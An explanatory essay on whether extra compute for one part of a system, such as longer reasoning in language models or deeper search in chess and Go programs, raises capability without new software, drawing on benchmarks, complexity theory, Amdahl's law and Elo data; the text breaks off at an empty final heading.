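# Can extra compute for one part of a system raise its capability without new software?

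## What does it mean to give one part of a system more compute?

Most systems that solve problems have parts with separate jobs. A chess program has one routine that searches ahead through possible moves and another that scores the positions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, passes text through a stack of processing steps. A brain has regions with different functions. Sometimes it is possible to give one part more compute, meaning that it does more calculation, and leave the rest unchanged. Engineers count compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations, each one addition or multiplication).

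*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) gives a clear example of a model solving more problems when it reasons for longer. Lorup tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model worked through 1,276 hard problems, about half mathematics and half graduate-level exam questions, and Lorup checked which answer it would give if its reasoning stopped at various lengths. It got 56.7% of the problems right at about 4,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one), 67.6% at 16,000 and 73.2% at 32,000. When Lorup let the unfinished reasoning continue to as many as 80,000 tokens, it got 75.7% right.

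The same unmodified model produced all these scores, on the same problems and with the same piece of reasoning cut off at different points. The longest runs solved about 240 more problems than the shortest. Did the model become more capable? Would extra compute help as much if it went to another part of the model, such as its memory or internal processing steps, or to a different kind of system?

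### Capability and software

People use "capability" in two ways, and much of the answer depends on which one they mean. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding tool, ties capability to the choice of model. It treats the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does on a request, as a matter of thoroughness. In that usage, extra effort can't raise capability, because capability is defined as something effort doesn't change.

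In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They used token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the budgets at which published evaluations stop. They argue that a low score may mean only that the budget ran out, so evaluators should report capability as a curve over compute rather than as one number.

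The question is worth asking because of the second usage, in which capability is the level of performance a system reaches on stated tasks with a stated amount of compute. Anthropic's distinction still holds, because the company reports that its larger models finish jobs that its smaller ones can't finish at any effort level. Performance can therefore have a ceiling set by something other than effort.

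"Software" includes the code that programmers wrote and, in systems that learn, the numbers that training produced, because those numbers determine what the system does with its input. A retrained model is therefore new software even if its code is unchanged, while a faster chip or a longer running time does not count as new software. Brains don't divide neatly in this way, but the closest thing they have to software is perhaps what a person has learned.

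### How a language model works

A language model operates on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model, as Anthropic explains.

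A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn input into probabilities, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers adjust the weights during training until the model predicts well. The weights then stay fixed during inference, the ordinary use of the model, and a model in this state is called frozen. Pasting a manual into the prompt will influence the reply, but it does not change the weights.

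Within a pass, each token starts as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and travels through a series of layers. Qwen3.5-9B has 32. A layer changes the hidden state by adding to it. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, write out the standard design, which comes to this once one leaves out some rescaling:

$$z = h + \text{Attention}(h)$$
$$h' = z + \text{FeedForward}(z)$$

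The layer takes in the state $h$ and passes $h'$ to the next layer. Attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

Both steps only add to the state, so the output has the same form as the input and can be sent through the same layer again. The later layers may not be able to use the result, however, because in training they only received states that had gone through that layer once.

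Many recent models divide the feed-forward network into experts, which are parallel sub-networks, and use only a few of them for each token. One such model, Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 276 billion weights but uses only 12 billion for any one token, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Using more experts per token is therefore an obvious way to try adding compute.

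Attention also needs a record of the earlier text. At every layer, the model stores a pair of entries for each token it has processed, so the record grows with the text (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, 2025). The context window, which serves as working memory, is the most text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models.

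Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use its own text as scratch paper. Tokens written for this purpose, before the answer, are called reasoning tokens. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked how many r's are in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter, counted 2 and was about to finish. The researchers' program blocked the token that ends the reasoning and appended the word "Wait". The model then went through the letters again and answered 3.

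### Three grades of extra compute

The mildest way to add compute is a *setting change*, which uses a control the system already has. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort levels, and Artificial Analysis ran its collection of benchmarks at each of them. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's output grew elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66. Lorup's token budgets are also setting changes.

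A *rewired run* executes the same weights in a new order or more often. Lys and colleagues took frozen models, including Google's small Gemma 2, and sent the hidden state through a block of middle layers several times instead of once. They trained nothing, but they had to write the loop. They also had to write a correction that blends the repeated states with the original one, because plain repetition lowered the score for every choice of layers they tried.

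With *retrained use*, the extra compute helps only after the model has been trained to use it. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model whose developers trained it from scratch to run its stack of 22 layers twice. Each token therefore passes through 44 layers, which nearly doubles the compute without increasing the size of the stored model.

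Strictly speaking, only the setting change involves no new software. A rewired run comes close, since it needs a little new code but leaves the weights unchanged, so any gain must draw on what the model had already learned. It seems fair to count it, as long as one states that it is included. Retrained use doesn't count, because the new weights are new software, and without a further comparison nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the compute.

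The grades apply to comparisons, not to systems. Claude's effort levels work because Anthropic trained the model to respond to them, and Thinking Machines Lab trained a similar control into its Inkling model, as Raschka reports. Muennighoff and colleagues gave their model further training on 1,000 worked examples before they tried to lengthen its reasoning. The extra compute is retrained use if we compare the original model with the trained one on a long budget, but a setting change if we compare the trained model on a short budget with the same model on a long one. The "Wait" trick takes a few lines of code outside the model but leaves the passes through the layers as they were. So "no new software" can only mean that none was added between the two runs, and plenty of earlier work may have gone into making the system able to use the compute at all.

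### Serial, parallel and merely faster

A system can perform the same number of FLOPs in series or in parallel. More serial compute means more steps in a row, each using the result of the one before, while more parallel compute means more independent steps at once. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, the solver can fill in many of the blanks independently, but a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions because the blanks depend on each other. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total calculation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors will speed up only the stack.

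Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives an exact definition of parallel and inherently serial problems. A problem with input size $N$ is parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a width within some fixed power of $N$ and a depth, the number of gates in a row, within some fixed power of $\log N$. Otherwise the problem is inherently serial. For an input of a million symbols, $\log_2 N$ is only about 20, so a parallel problem of that size can be solved in a fairly short chain of steps, but an inherently serial one can't unless the circuit becomes impossibly wide.

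Liu and colleagues assume, as most specialists do, that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. They concede that the definition applies to a problem in general. A parallel shortcut may still solve most of the instances that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

A single pass through a language model uses a fixed number of layers however long the problem is, so its serial depth is fixed. Reasoning tokens and repeated layers both lift that limit. In a model with 32 layers, 4,096 reasoning tokens allow a chain of up to about 131,000 layer steps, and 32,768 tokens allow about a million. Repeating layers carries more information forward than writing tokens does. A token that the model writes and reads back in at the first layer holds about 15 bits, while repeated layers pass on the whole hidden state, which is about 41,000 bits in an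 example from Zhu and colleagues.

Switching on more experts adds parallel compute, and so does running several independent attempts at a problem and taking a vote. A budget of 32,000 tokens can cover one long chain of reasoning or eight chains of 4,000, and the two can give different results. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on plain question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model acts step by step in a software environment.

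Running the same work faster is different from both. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 offers five reasoning levels and, as a separate feature, a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed. The levels change how much the model computes, while fast mode changes how long the user waits. Inkling, according to Hugging Face, has additional layers that guess several tokens ahead so that the main model can check the guesses together. This takes more calculation but produces the same answer sooner. Speed raises capability only when time is limited. A chess program with ten seconds per move will search further on a faster chip, and the additional search improves its play.

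### Units of measurement

Researchers report gains in several units:

- A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages, so Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 56.7% to 73.2% is 16.5 points, although it is 29% in relative terms.
- The standard error is the typical distance by which a score would miss its true value through the luck of which questions came up. When Lys and colleagues report a rise from 68.75% to 69.53%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points on each score, chance could easily account for it.
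- An Elo rating, which comes from chess, expresses strength through results against opponents: on the usual scale a lead of 100 predicts 64% of the points, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%.
- A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 for no straight-line relation.
- An effect size in standard deviations divides the difference between two group averages by the usual spread among individuals, so that half a standard deviation on an IQ test, where the spread is 15, is 7.5 points.

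## Why might extra compute for one part help, and what could stop it?

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2002) listed the ability to give one part of a mind more compute among the advantages that artificial minds might have over human ones. Human brains, he wrote, have "very poor support" for diverting processing power from one subsystem to another in real time. A person adding up a restaurant bill can't reassign some of the brain tissue that recognizes faces to the arithmetic. A computer can do something like this easily, because the same processor can run any part of a program.

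Yudkowsky also described how an AI might exploit this. If it tracks its own processes and finds that extra computing power for one of them tends to produce useful thoughts in a certain kind of situation, it can give that process more power whenever the situation comes up. The AI's total computing power can also grow, whereas the human brain's has an upper limit typical of the species. An AI project with a promising result might get the money to run its program on hundreds of times as much hardware.

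In his account, though, intelligence comes from many interdependent subsystems that each contribute to several talents, rather than from a separate part for each talent. People might differ in a talent because they differ in the resources of one subsystem, but that doesn't mean the subsystem could produce the talent alone. A chess program plays better when it searches further, but the search would be useless without a way to score the positions it reaches.

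Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, treated serial and parallel power separately. Extra serial power makes a mind faster, and even a 10% lead in speed gives it more than a month of extra thinking time per year. The benefit of extra parallel power is less obvious, because not every task can be split up. Sotala suggested that it might provide "something like a greater working memory equivalent", letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more things in a decision. He reasoned that because the brain is massively parallel, at least some of the algorithms behind general intelligence must be able to run on parallel hardware.

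The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people can hold only about four or five chunks of information in working memory. He warned against comparing that number directly with a computer's RAM, but he expected digital minds to have larger working memories and thought they might intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people can only work through slowly. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes the passage.

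He listed editability as a separate advantage. His example was a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain. Researchers could easily test the effect of adding neurons to a particular area of its cortex, or of making the neurons there more or less excitable.

Bostrom argued that the experiment would be easy to run, but he didn't predict the result. The experiment also adds more than compute, because new neurons need connections to the old ones, and the strengths of those connections are the brain's nearest equivalent of a model's weights. That makes it closer to retrained use than to a setting change. Yudkowsky's diverted processing power is a setting change if the receiving part can already use it.

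### Two doubts

Yudkowsky himself raised a doubt in the same 2002 text. He discussed AI systems that improve their own code by a process about as complex as a classical search tree, in which a program tries each option, then each option that follows from it, and so on. More computing power can sometimes bring such a system further improvements, but he called this "an exponential investment for a linear improvement". He also thought the kinds of improvement it could make would stay limited, however much computing power it had.

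It is easy to see where the exponential comes from. If there are $b$ options at every step, a program that looks $d$ steps ahead has to examine about $b^d$ sequences. With enough compute to examine $C$ sequences, it therefore reaches a depth of

$$d = \frac{\log C}{\log b}$$

With ten options per step, looking six steps ahead instead of three takes a thousand times the compute. Lorup's results for Qwen3.5-9B follow a similar pattern, although the model was writing out reasoning rather than searching a tree. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, each doubling added about 5.5 percentage points.

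Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described a general version of this argument. If most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing power for linear gains, then AIs that invest in improving themselves will soon stall. He rejected the conclusion, partly because human ancestors became much more intelligent without exponentially larger brains. But he attributed most of this gain to better algorithms, so it is weak evidence about giving unchanged software more compute. He also said he knew relatively little about the returns on size alone.

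An exponentially growing need for compute is also easier to meet for one part than for a whole system. If a part uses 1% of a system's compute, giving it ten times as much raises the system's total by only 9%. The first few doublings of the part's compute may be well worthwhile, even if the twentieth is infeasible.

The other doubt was a practical one, about whether neural networks could easily use more compute at runtime. In a written conversation from late 2021, Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that he thought AI would scale faster than human brains had, because with AI "you could just run more and more of it". Ngo replied that he had come to believe this argument less after looking into the details, since it was then "pretty difficult to throw more compute at neural networks at runtime", though he still considered the difference between brains and machines important. Yudkowsky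 answered that architectures that have trouble using more compute are likely to need better versions for that reason, and that these would plausibly arrive before general intelligence became practical.

Ngo's description fitted the language models of the time. He and Yudkowsky were discussing GPT-3, which had no effort setting and usually went straight to its answer. Five years later, such settings are common. Developers removed the obstacle, as Yudkowsky expected, but mostly by training models to reason at length and much less by replacing the layered architecture.

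### Amdahl's law

Even if a part can use more compute, the rest of the system limits the benefit. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward an exact form of this limit for running time.

Suppose that a program takes one unit of time and that one part accounts for a fraction $f$ of it. Engineers make that part $n$ times faster and leave everything else alone. The rest still takes $1-f$, and the part now takes $f/n$. The whole program is therefore faster by a factor of

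$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

Sotala gives the formula for a program running on $n$ processors, where $f$ is the share of the work that can run in parallel, but the algebra is the same.

If a part uses 40% of a program's running time and becomes 10 times faster, the new running time is $0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64$ of the original, so the program runs 1.56 times as fast. Even if the part took no time, the program would still need the other 0.6, so it could run at most $1/0.6$, or 1.67, times as fast. The tenfold speedup already saves 90% of the time that speeding up this part could save. The part then takes up only about 6% of the running time, so further effort would help more elsewhere.

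A well-known reply to Amdahl, which Sotala credits to a 1988 paper by Gustafson, is that in practice the parallel portion of a problem grows as people add data, while the serial portion stays about the same. Extra processors therefore let them solve a larger problem or solve it in more detail. In the example, the faster part could keep running for 40% of the time and do ten times as much work, so the program would do $0.6 + 4 = 4.6$ times as much work as before in the same time.

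Gustafson's case is closer to a chess program searching for longer or a language model reasoning for longer, since the aim there is a better answer rather than a quicker one. But 4.6 times as much work doesn't make an answer 4.6 times as good, so we need a different calculation to estimate how much the answer improves.

### The same limit for quality

Imagine a system that answers questions about pictures in two stages. Its perception part works out what is in the picture, and its reasoning part works out the answer from that. Perception is right 80% of the time and reasoning 70% of the time. If the two are independent, the system succeeds with probability

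$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$

Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 80%, and perfect perception only to 70%. At the start, it hardly matters which part gets the extra compute. Adding ten points to reasoning gives 64%, and adding ten points to perception gives 63%. Once reasoning is perfect, more compute for it gains nothing, while each point added to perception raises the result by a full point.

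Independence here means that a picture that is hard to perceive is no more likely than any other to come with a hard reasoning problem. This is often false. The system can succeed up to 70% of the time if both parts fail on the same questions, but only 50% of the time if their failures overlap as little as possible.

The 80% ceiling assumes that a mistake in perception always leads to a wrong answer, but it doesn't depend on independence. The assumption fails if the system makes a lucky guess, or if the reasoning part detects a contradiction and goes back to the picture.

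The bottleneck can also need more and more resources for each extra unit of output. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of labor, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and the third takes three. Nine meals therefore take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. If the buns no longer needed any labor, the cooks would have nine units to spare, but they still couldn't make a tenth meal, because the tenth hot dog takes ten. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that a more efficient brain region may free up neurons, but this won't allow much more thinking if the limiting region scales badly.

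One clue to the bottleneck in a real system is which resource people never leave idle. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, and Yudkowsky infers from this that the researchers' thinking limits the pace of the work more than the instruments do. In astronomy and high-energy physics, by contrast, every minute of apparatus time is booked. He suggests that thinking twice as fast would just leave astronomers more frustrated about telescope time.

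### A real case: reasoning about pictures

Something close to the two-stage example appeared in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) assembled 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. They asked 18 recent models each question six times and compared low effort settings with high ones.

The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. This is a strict measure. A model that got every question right 98% of the time would score only about 72%, so small differences in accuracy look large. Here are four of the models at low effort and at their highest:

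| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

Averaged over all 18 models, high effort added 28.5 points on questions about following strict constraints and 26.2 on manipulating symbols by rule. It added only 1.9 points on counting objects in a picture and 2.0 on interpreting arrows and pointers. Most of the vision scores had plenty of room to rise, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was an exception, gaining nearly 20 points on vision. The fall for Gemini 4 Hydrogen may be partly chance, since it is based on 51 groups of questions and the 95% interval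 around the high-effort score runs from about 35% to 61%.

Gemini 3.6 Flash is perhaps the most informative model, because Kelly and colleagues also ran it without reasoning. It then scored 2.2% on mathematics and 14.9% on vision. With about 1,000 reasoning tokens on average, it scored 56.5% on mathematics and 30.5% on vision. With about 3,500, its mathematics score rose to 69.6%, but its vision score did not improve, at 29.2%. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning first fixes the errors it can, and the remaining errors are misreadings of the picture.

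The wrong answers fit that explanation. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. That figure wouldn't hold in everyday use, because more than half of the questions had images and the team kept only questions that at least one of an earlier set of models got wrong. The comparison between effort levels is more reliable because it tests each model against itself on the same questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer reliably, also shows consistent weaknesses in current models.

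### When the missing ingredient is serial steps

For some problems, the bottleneck is the number of sequential steps. There are mathematical results on this for the transformer, the standard layered design of language models.

A single pass has a fixed serial depth, so theorists compare it with a class of circuits called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The width of these circuits can grow as a fixed power of the input length, but their depth is fixed. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that answer without written steps inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

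*Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the example of deciding whether any route connects two given points in a network, such as two towns on a road map. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't do this directly for networks of every size. The result isn't certain because it rests on a standard assumption in complexity theory that nobody has proved.

Making the layers wider is impractical. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that, with the depth fixed, the width would probably have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length to get beyond $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Repeating layers works much better. For the route problem, the number of repeats only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Intuitively, each round can double the distance covered. If one round has found which points lie within four links of each other, the next can join pairs of these stretches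 to find points within eight links, and 20 doublings cover routes of more than a million links.

Reasoning tokens also lift the limit, but it takes more of them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains as the number of written steps grows with the input length $n$:

- About $\log n$ steps add little.
- About $n$ steps allow it to recognize every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading.
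- A number of steps that grows as a power of $n$ allows it to solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a power of $n$, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result.

Li and colleagues (2024) proved a related result about circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that a transformer of constant depth that writes $T$ steps can simulate any Boolean circuit with $T$ logic gates. For example, the model could write the output of one gate per token, computing each output by looking back at the tokens that hold that gate's inputs.

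These theorems are about what some transformer could do with suitable weights. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights or that a particular frozen model has them. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so a model with 32 layers may still solve the route problem on a small map.

In practice, models can fail on quite short chains of steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment with Codex, a programming model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. The problems were chains of simple text operations, and the success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. In another experiment, a model had to evaluate polynomials after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Without any change to its weights, it got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out the intermediate steps.

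### Conditions for a gain

The arguments and evidence suggest that extra compute for one part makes the whole system more capable only if that part is a bottleneck. Whether it is depends on the task. At low effort, too little reasoning held Gemini 4 Carbon back in mathematics, but it was not the main problem with pictures. Once a part improves enough, something else becomes the limit.

The part must also be able to use extra compute to improve its output. A search routine can keep searching, even if each further step takes more compute than the last. A stack of layers that runs once per token can't use extra compute unless someone adds a loop or the model writes more tokens.

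Finally, the other parts must be able to use what the improved part produces. Plain repetition of layers probably failed for this reason in the tests by Lys and colleagues. Bostrom's extra neurons could have the same problem, since their signals would reach regions whose connections had formed without them.

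## What happens when a game-playing program searches for longer?

Game programs are the cleanest test of giving extra compute to one part of a system, because their parts are easy to keep separate. The search routine can examine a thousand times as many positions while the rules and the evaluator, which estimates who is winning in a given position, stay the same. A longer search therefore requires changing only a setting.

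### How tree search works

A game-playing program searches a tree of the possible moves from a position, the replies to each move, and so on. A move by one side is called a ply. The FAQ for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, explains the basic method, minimax. The program evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the move with the best score for itself and that its opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program with the worst score.

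Suppose move A wins a pawn and move B is a quiet move. After one ply, the evaluator scores A at +1 and B at 0, so the program plays A. If it searches two plies, it finds a reply to A that captures the program's queen, for a score of −8, while the best reply to B leaves the score at 0, so it plays B instead. The evaluator is the same, but the program has applied it to a later position, where the queen is already lost and the loss is easier to score than the threat was.

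The starting position in chess has 20 possible moves, and most later positions have more. Even at millions of positions per second, a program that examined everything would get only about eight to ten plies deep. Stockfish therefore prunes, skipping most branches that look bad, and it searches some important ones, such as checks, further. *Useful data*, a page of the project's wiki, lists how many positions each version examines from the starting position. Stockfish 17.1 examines about 357,000 to reach depth 20 and 6.1 million to reach depth 30, so each further ply multiplies the number of positions by only about 1.33. Because it prunes, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a full search would have found early.

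### Search with a neural network

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network to direct the search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value, its estimate of who will win. The program then builds a tree through many simulations, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe:

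1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated yet.
2. It runs the network on that position.
3. It passes the value back along the path and updates the average for every move on the way.

At each point in the first step, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest $Q(a) + U(a)$. $Q(a)$ is the average value found after that move so far, and

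$$U(a) = c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is how often the program has tried it, $N$ is the number of simulations through the position and $c$ is a constant. Take $c = 1.5$ and $N = 100$. A favorite with probability 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.10 gets $0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21$. A less likely move with probability 0.1, four tries and an average of 0.05 gets $0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35$, so the next simulation goes there. If the move turns out badly, its average falls and the program returns to the favorite. In the end it plays the move with the most tries.

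Silver and colleagues also entered the network in a tournament without any search, playing its most probable move each turn. Its Elo rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, higher than every other program in the tournament. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, though no match could confirm this directly.

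Most of this extra compute runs the network on more positions, but the network does the same calculation for each one as before. It had also learned in training to predict the moves search would choose, so its weights already held some of the benefit of searching. Jones (2021) later measured how far training and search can replace each other in the board game Hex.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) tested a small chess network of this type with different amounts of search. The network's rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, and the last 90,000 added 137. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points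 either way. The largest searches ran up to 16 simulations in parallel, and fully serial searches might have gained a little more.

### Elo per doubling

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had his chess machine Belle play 20-game matches against versions of itself that searched deeper. The version that searched three plies scored 4 points out of 20 against the version that searched four. An extra ply added about 250 rating points at first. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much computation, that is about 100 points per doubling of computation. Thompson saw the gains shrink above a rating of about 2,000.

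*Experiments*, a collection of computer-chess tests, includes matches in which Stockfish 9 played a copy of itself that had twice as much time:

| Time for 40 moves (slower copy had double) | Games | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 109 | 55% | 5.1 |
| 1 minute | 500 | 83 | 61% | 4.0 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 66 | 63% | 3.1 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 46 | 65% | 2.3 |
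| 20 minutes | 100 | 45 | 67% | 2.3 |

The last match has a standard error of about 20 points, so it's unclear whether the decline had really stopped.

A longer search still helps newer software almost as much as older software. In the wiki's tests, a 20% advantage in time was worth 31 points to Stockfish 5 and 29 to Stockfish 17.1, which came out in 2025. But the software also matters a great deal. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in fast games, and about 16 times as much in slower ones.

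The wiki also compares serial and parallel search. Running one processor thread for eight times as long raised the program's rating by 218 points, while running eight threads for the original time raised it by 179. Parallel search therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain from serial search for roughly the same amount of calculation.

Another Stockfish test shows the bottleneck moving from search time to memory. The developers varied the size of the table in which the program stores positions it has already examined. In games with about a minute per side, 16 megabytes worked as well as 64. With four times as long to search, Stockfish played about 21 points weaker with 16 megabytes than with a large table, because the longer search filled the small one.

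### Why the returns shrink

Search depth grows only with the logarithm of compute, so the rating would grow logarithmically even if every extra ply added the same number of points. In practice, later plies add fewer. The Stockfish wiki reports a gain of 191 points for searching eight plies instead of seven, but only 52 for searching 18 instead of 17. Presumably an extra ply changes the choice of move less often when the search is already deep, and the changes it does make matter less.

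Draws also shrink rating differences. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly the better program, but it scored 58.5% of the points, a lead of only about 60 Elo. Without the draws, its lead would be about 390 Elo.

The choice of openings can greatly change the measured lead of one program over another, because balanced openings lead to more draws. In slower games at equal time, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points when the games began from positions that favored one side, but by only 72 when they began from balanced ones. On a measure that leaves out tied pairs of games, the leads were 221 and 205.

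In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the engine tester Adam Hair argued that the fall in points per doubling is largely an artifact of draws. The Stockfish 9 matches support this only in part. Wins per loss also fell, from 5.1 to 2.3, so even with draws excluded, the gain per doubling roughly halved, from about 280 Elo points to 145. Draws can also reflect a real limit on improvement. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a nearly perfect program has little left to gain from a balanced opening.

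The choice of unit affects the conclusion too, because Elo is itself a logarithm. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains this with a strength number $\gamma$ for each player, such that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\gamma_i / (\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of $\gamma$, plus a constant. If each doubling of compute $C$ adds $k$ points, then

$$\gamma \propto C^{\,k/120}$$

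approximately. At Thompson's 100 points per doubling, ten times the compute makes the odds against a fixed opponent 6.8 times as good. At 45 points, it makes them 2.4 times as good.

Yudkowsky cites the history of chess programs as evidence on whether exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains. The gains in rating are linear, but the odds of winning grow as a power of compute. The right measure depends on the purpose. Another 100 rating points don't help someone who only wants a program that beats every human, because chess programs passed that level long ago.

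### When more search makes play worse

Zuckerman et al. note that in popular games such as chess and checkers, deeper search has almost always produced a better player. But in the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently discovered that in infinitely many games, deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions. Nau called such games pathological in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*.

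Suppose, for example, that every position is either won or lost for the program, that each side always has two moves, and that the evaluator misjudges a random 10% of positions. If the program evaluates its current position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose the position is lost and the program searches two plies ahead.

Both of its moves lead to lost positions. Assume that after each of them the opponent has one reply that wins and one that is a blunder. The program will misjudge such a move if the evaluator gets the winning reply wrong and the blunder right, which has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The current position looks won if either move does, so the chance of error is

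$$1 - 0.91^2 \approx 0.17$$

Looking ahead has made the judgment worse. But if both of the opponent's replies win, the evaluator misjudges a move only when it gets both replies wrong, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. With two moves to judge, the chance of error is then $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%, so looking ahead has helped a great deal.

Whether searching deeper improves play depends partly on whether neighboring positions tend to have the same outcome. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) lists this local similarity, along with the number of moves available at each step, among the main factors that explain pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions. In chess, a side that is a queen ahead is usually still winning after most sequences of moves, which helps to explain why deeper search works so well.

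Even in chess, a longer search can make a program play worse if it relies on a false assumption. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, in games it started without its queen. Against a fixed opponent, it won 23% of games with 100 simulations per move and 35% with 800, but only 25% with 20,000. Without a queen, the program needs its opponent to make mistakes, but the longer the standard search runs, the more it assumes that the opponent will find the best replies. Leela's developers had therefore limited the search to about 800 simulations in these games.

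Joshi changed the search so that, after a certain number of simulations, it stops improving the opponent's replies. The program then won 37%, 58% and 82% of its games at the same three settings. The neural network was the same, but the extra compute that had harmed the program's play under the old code now helped it a great deal.

### A flaw that survives more search

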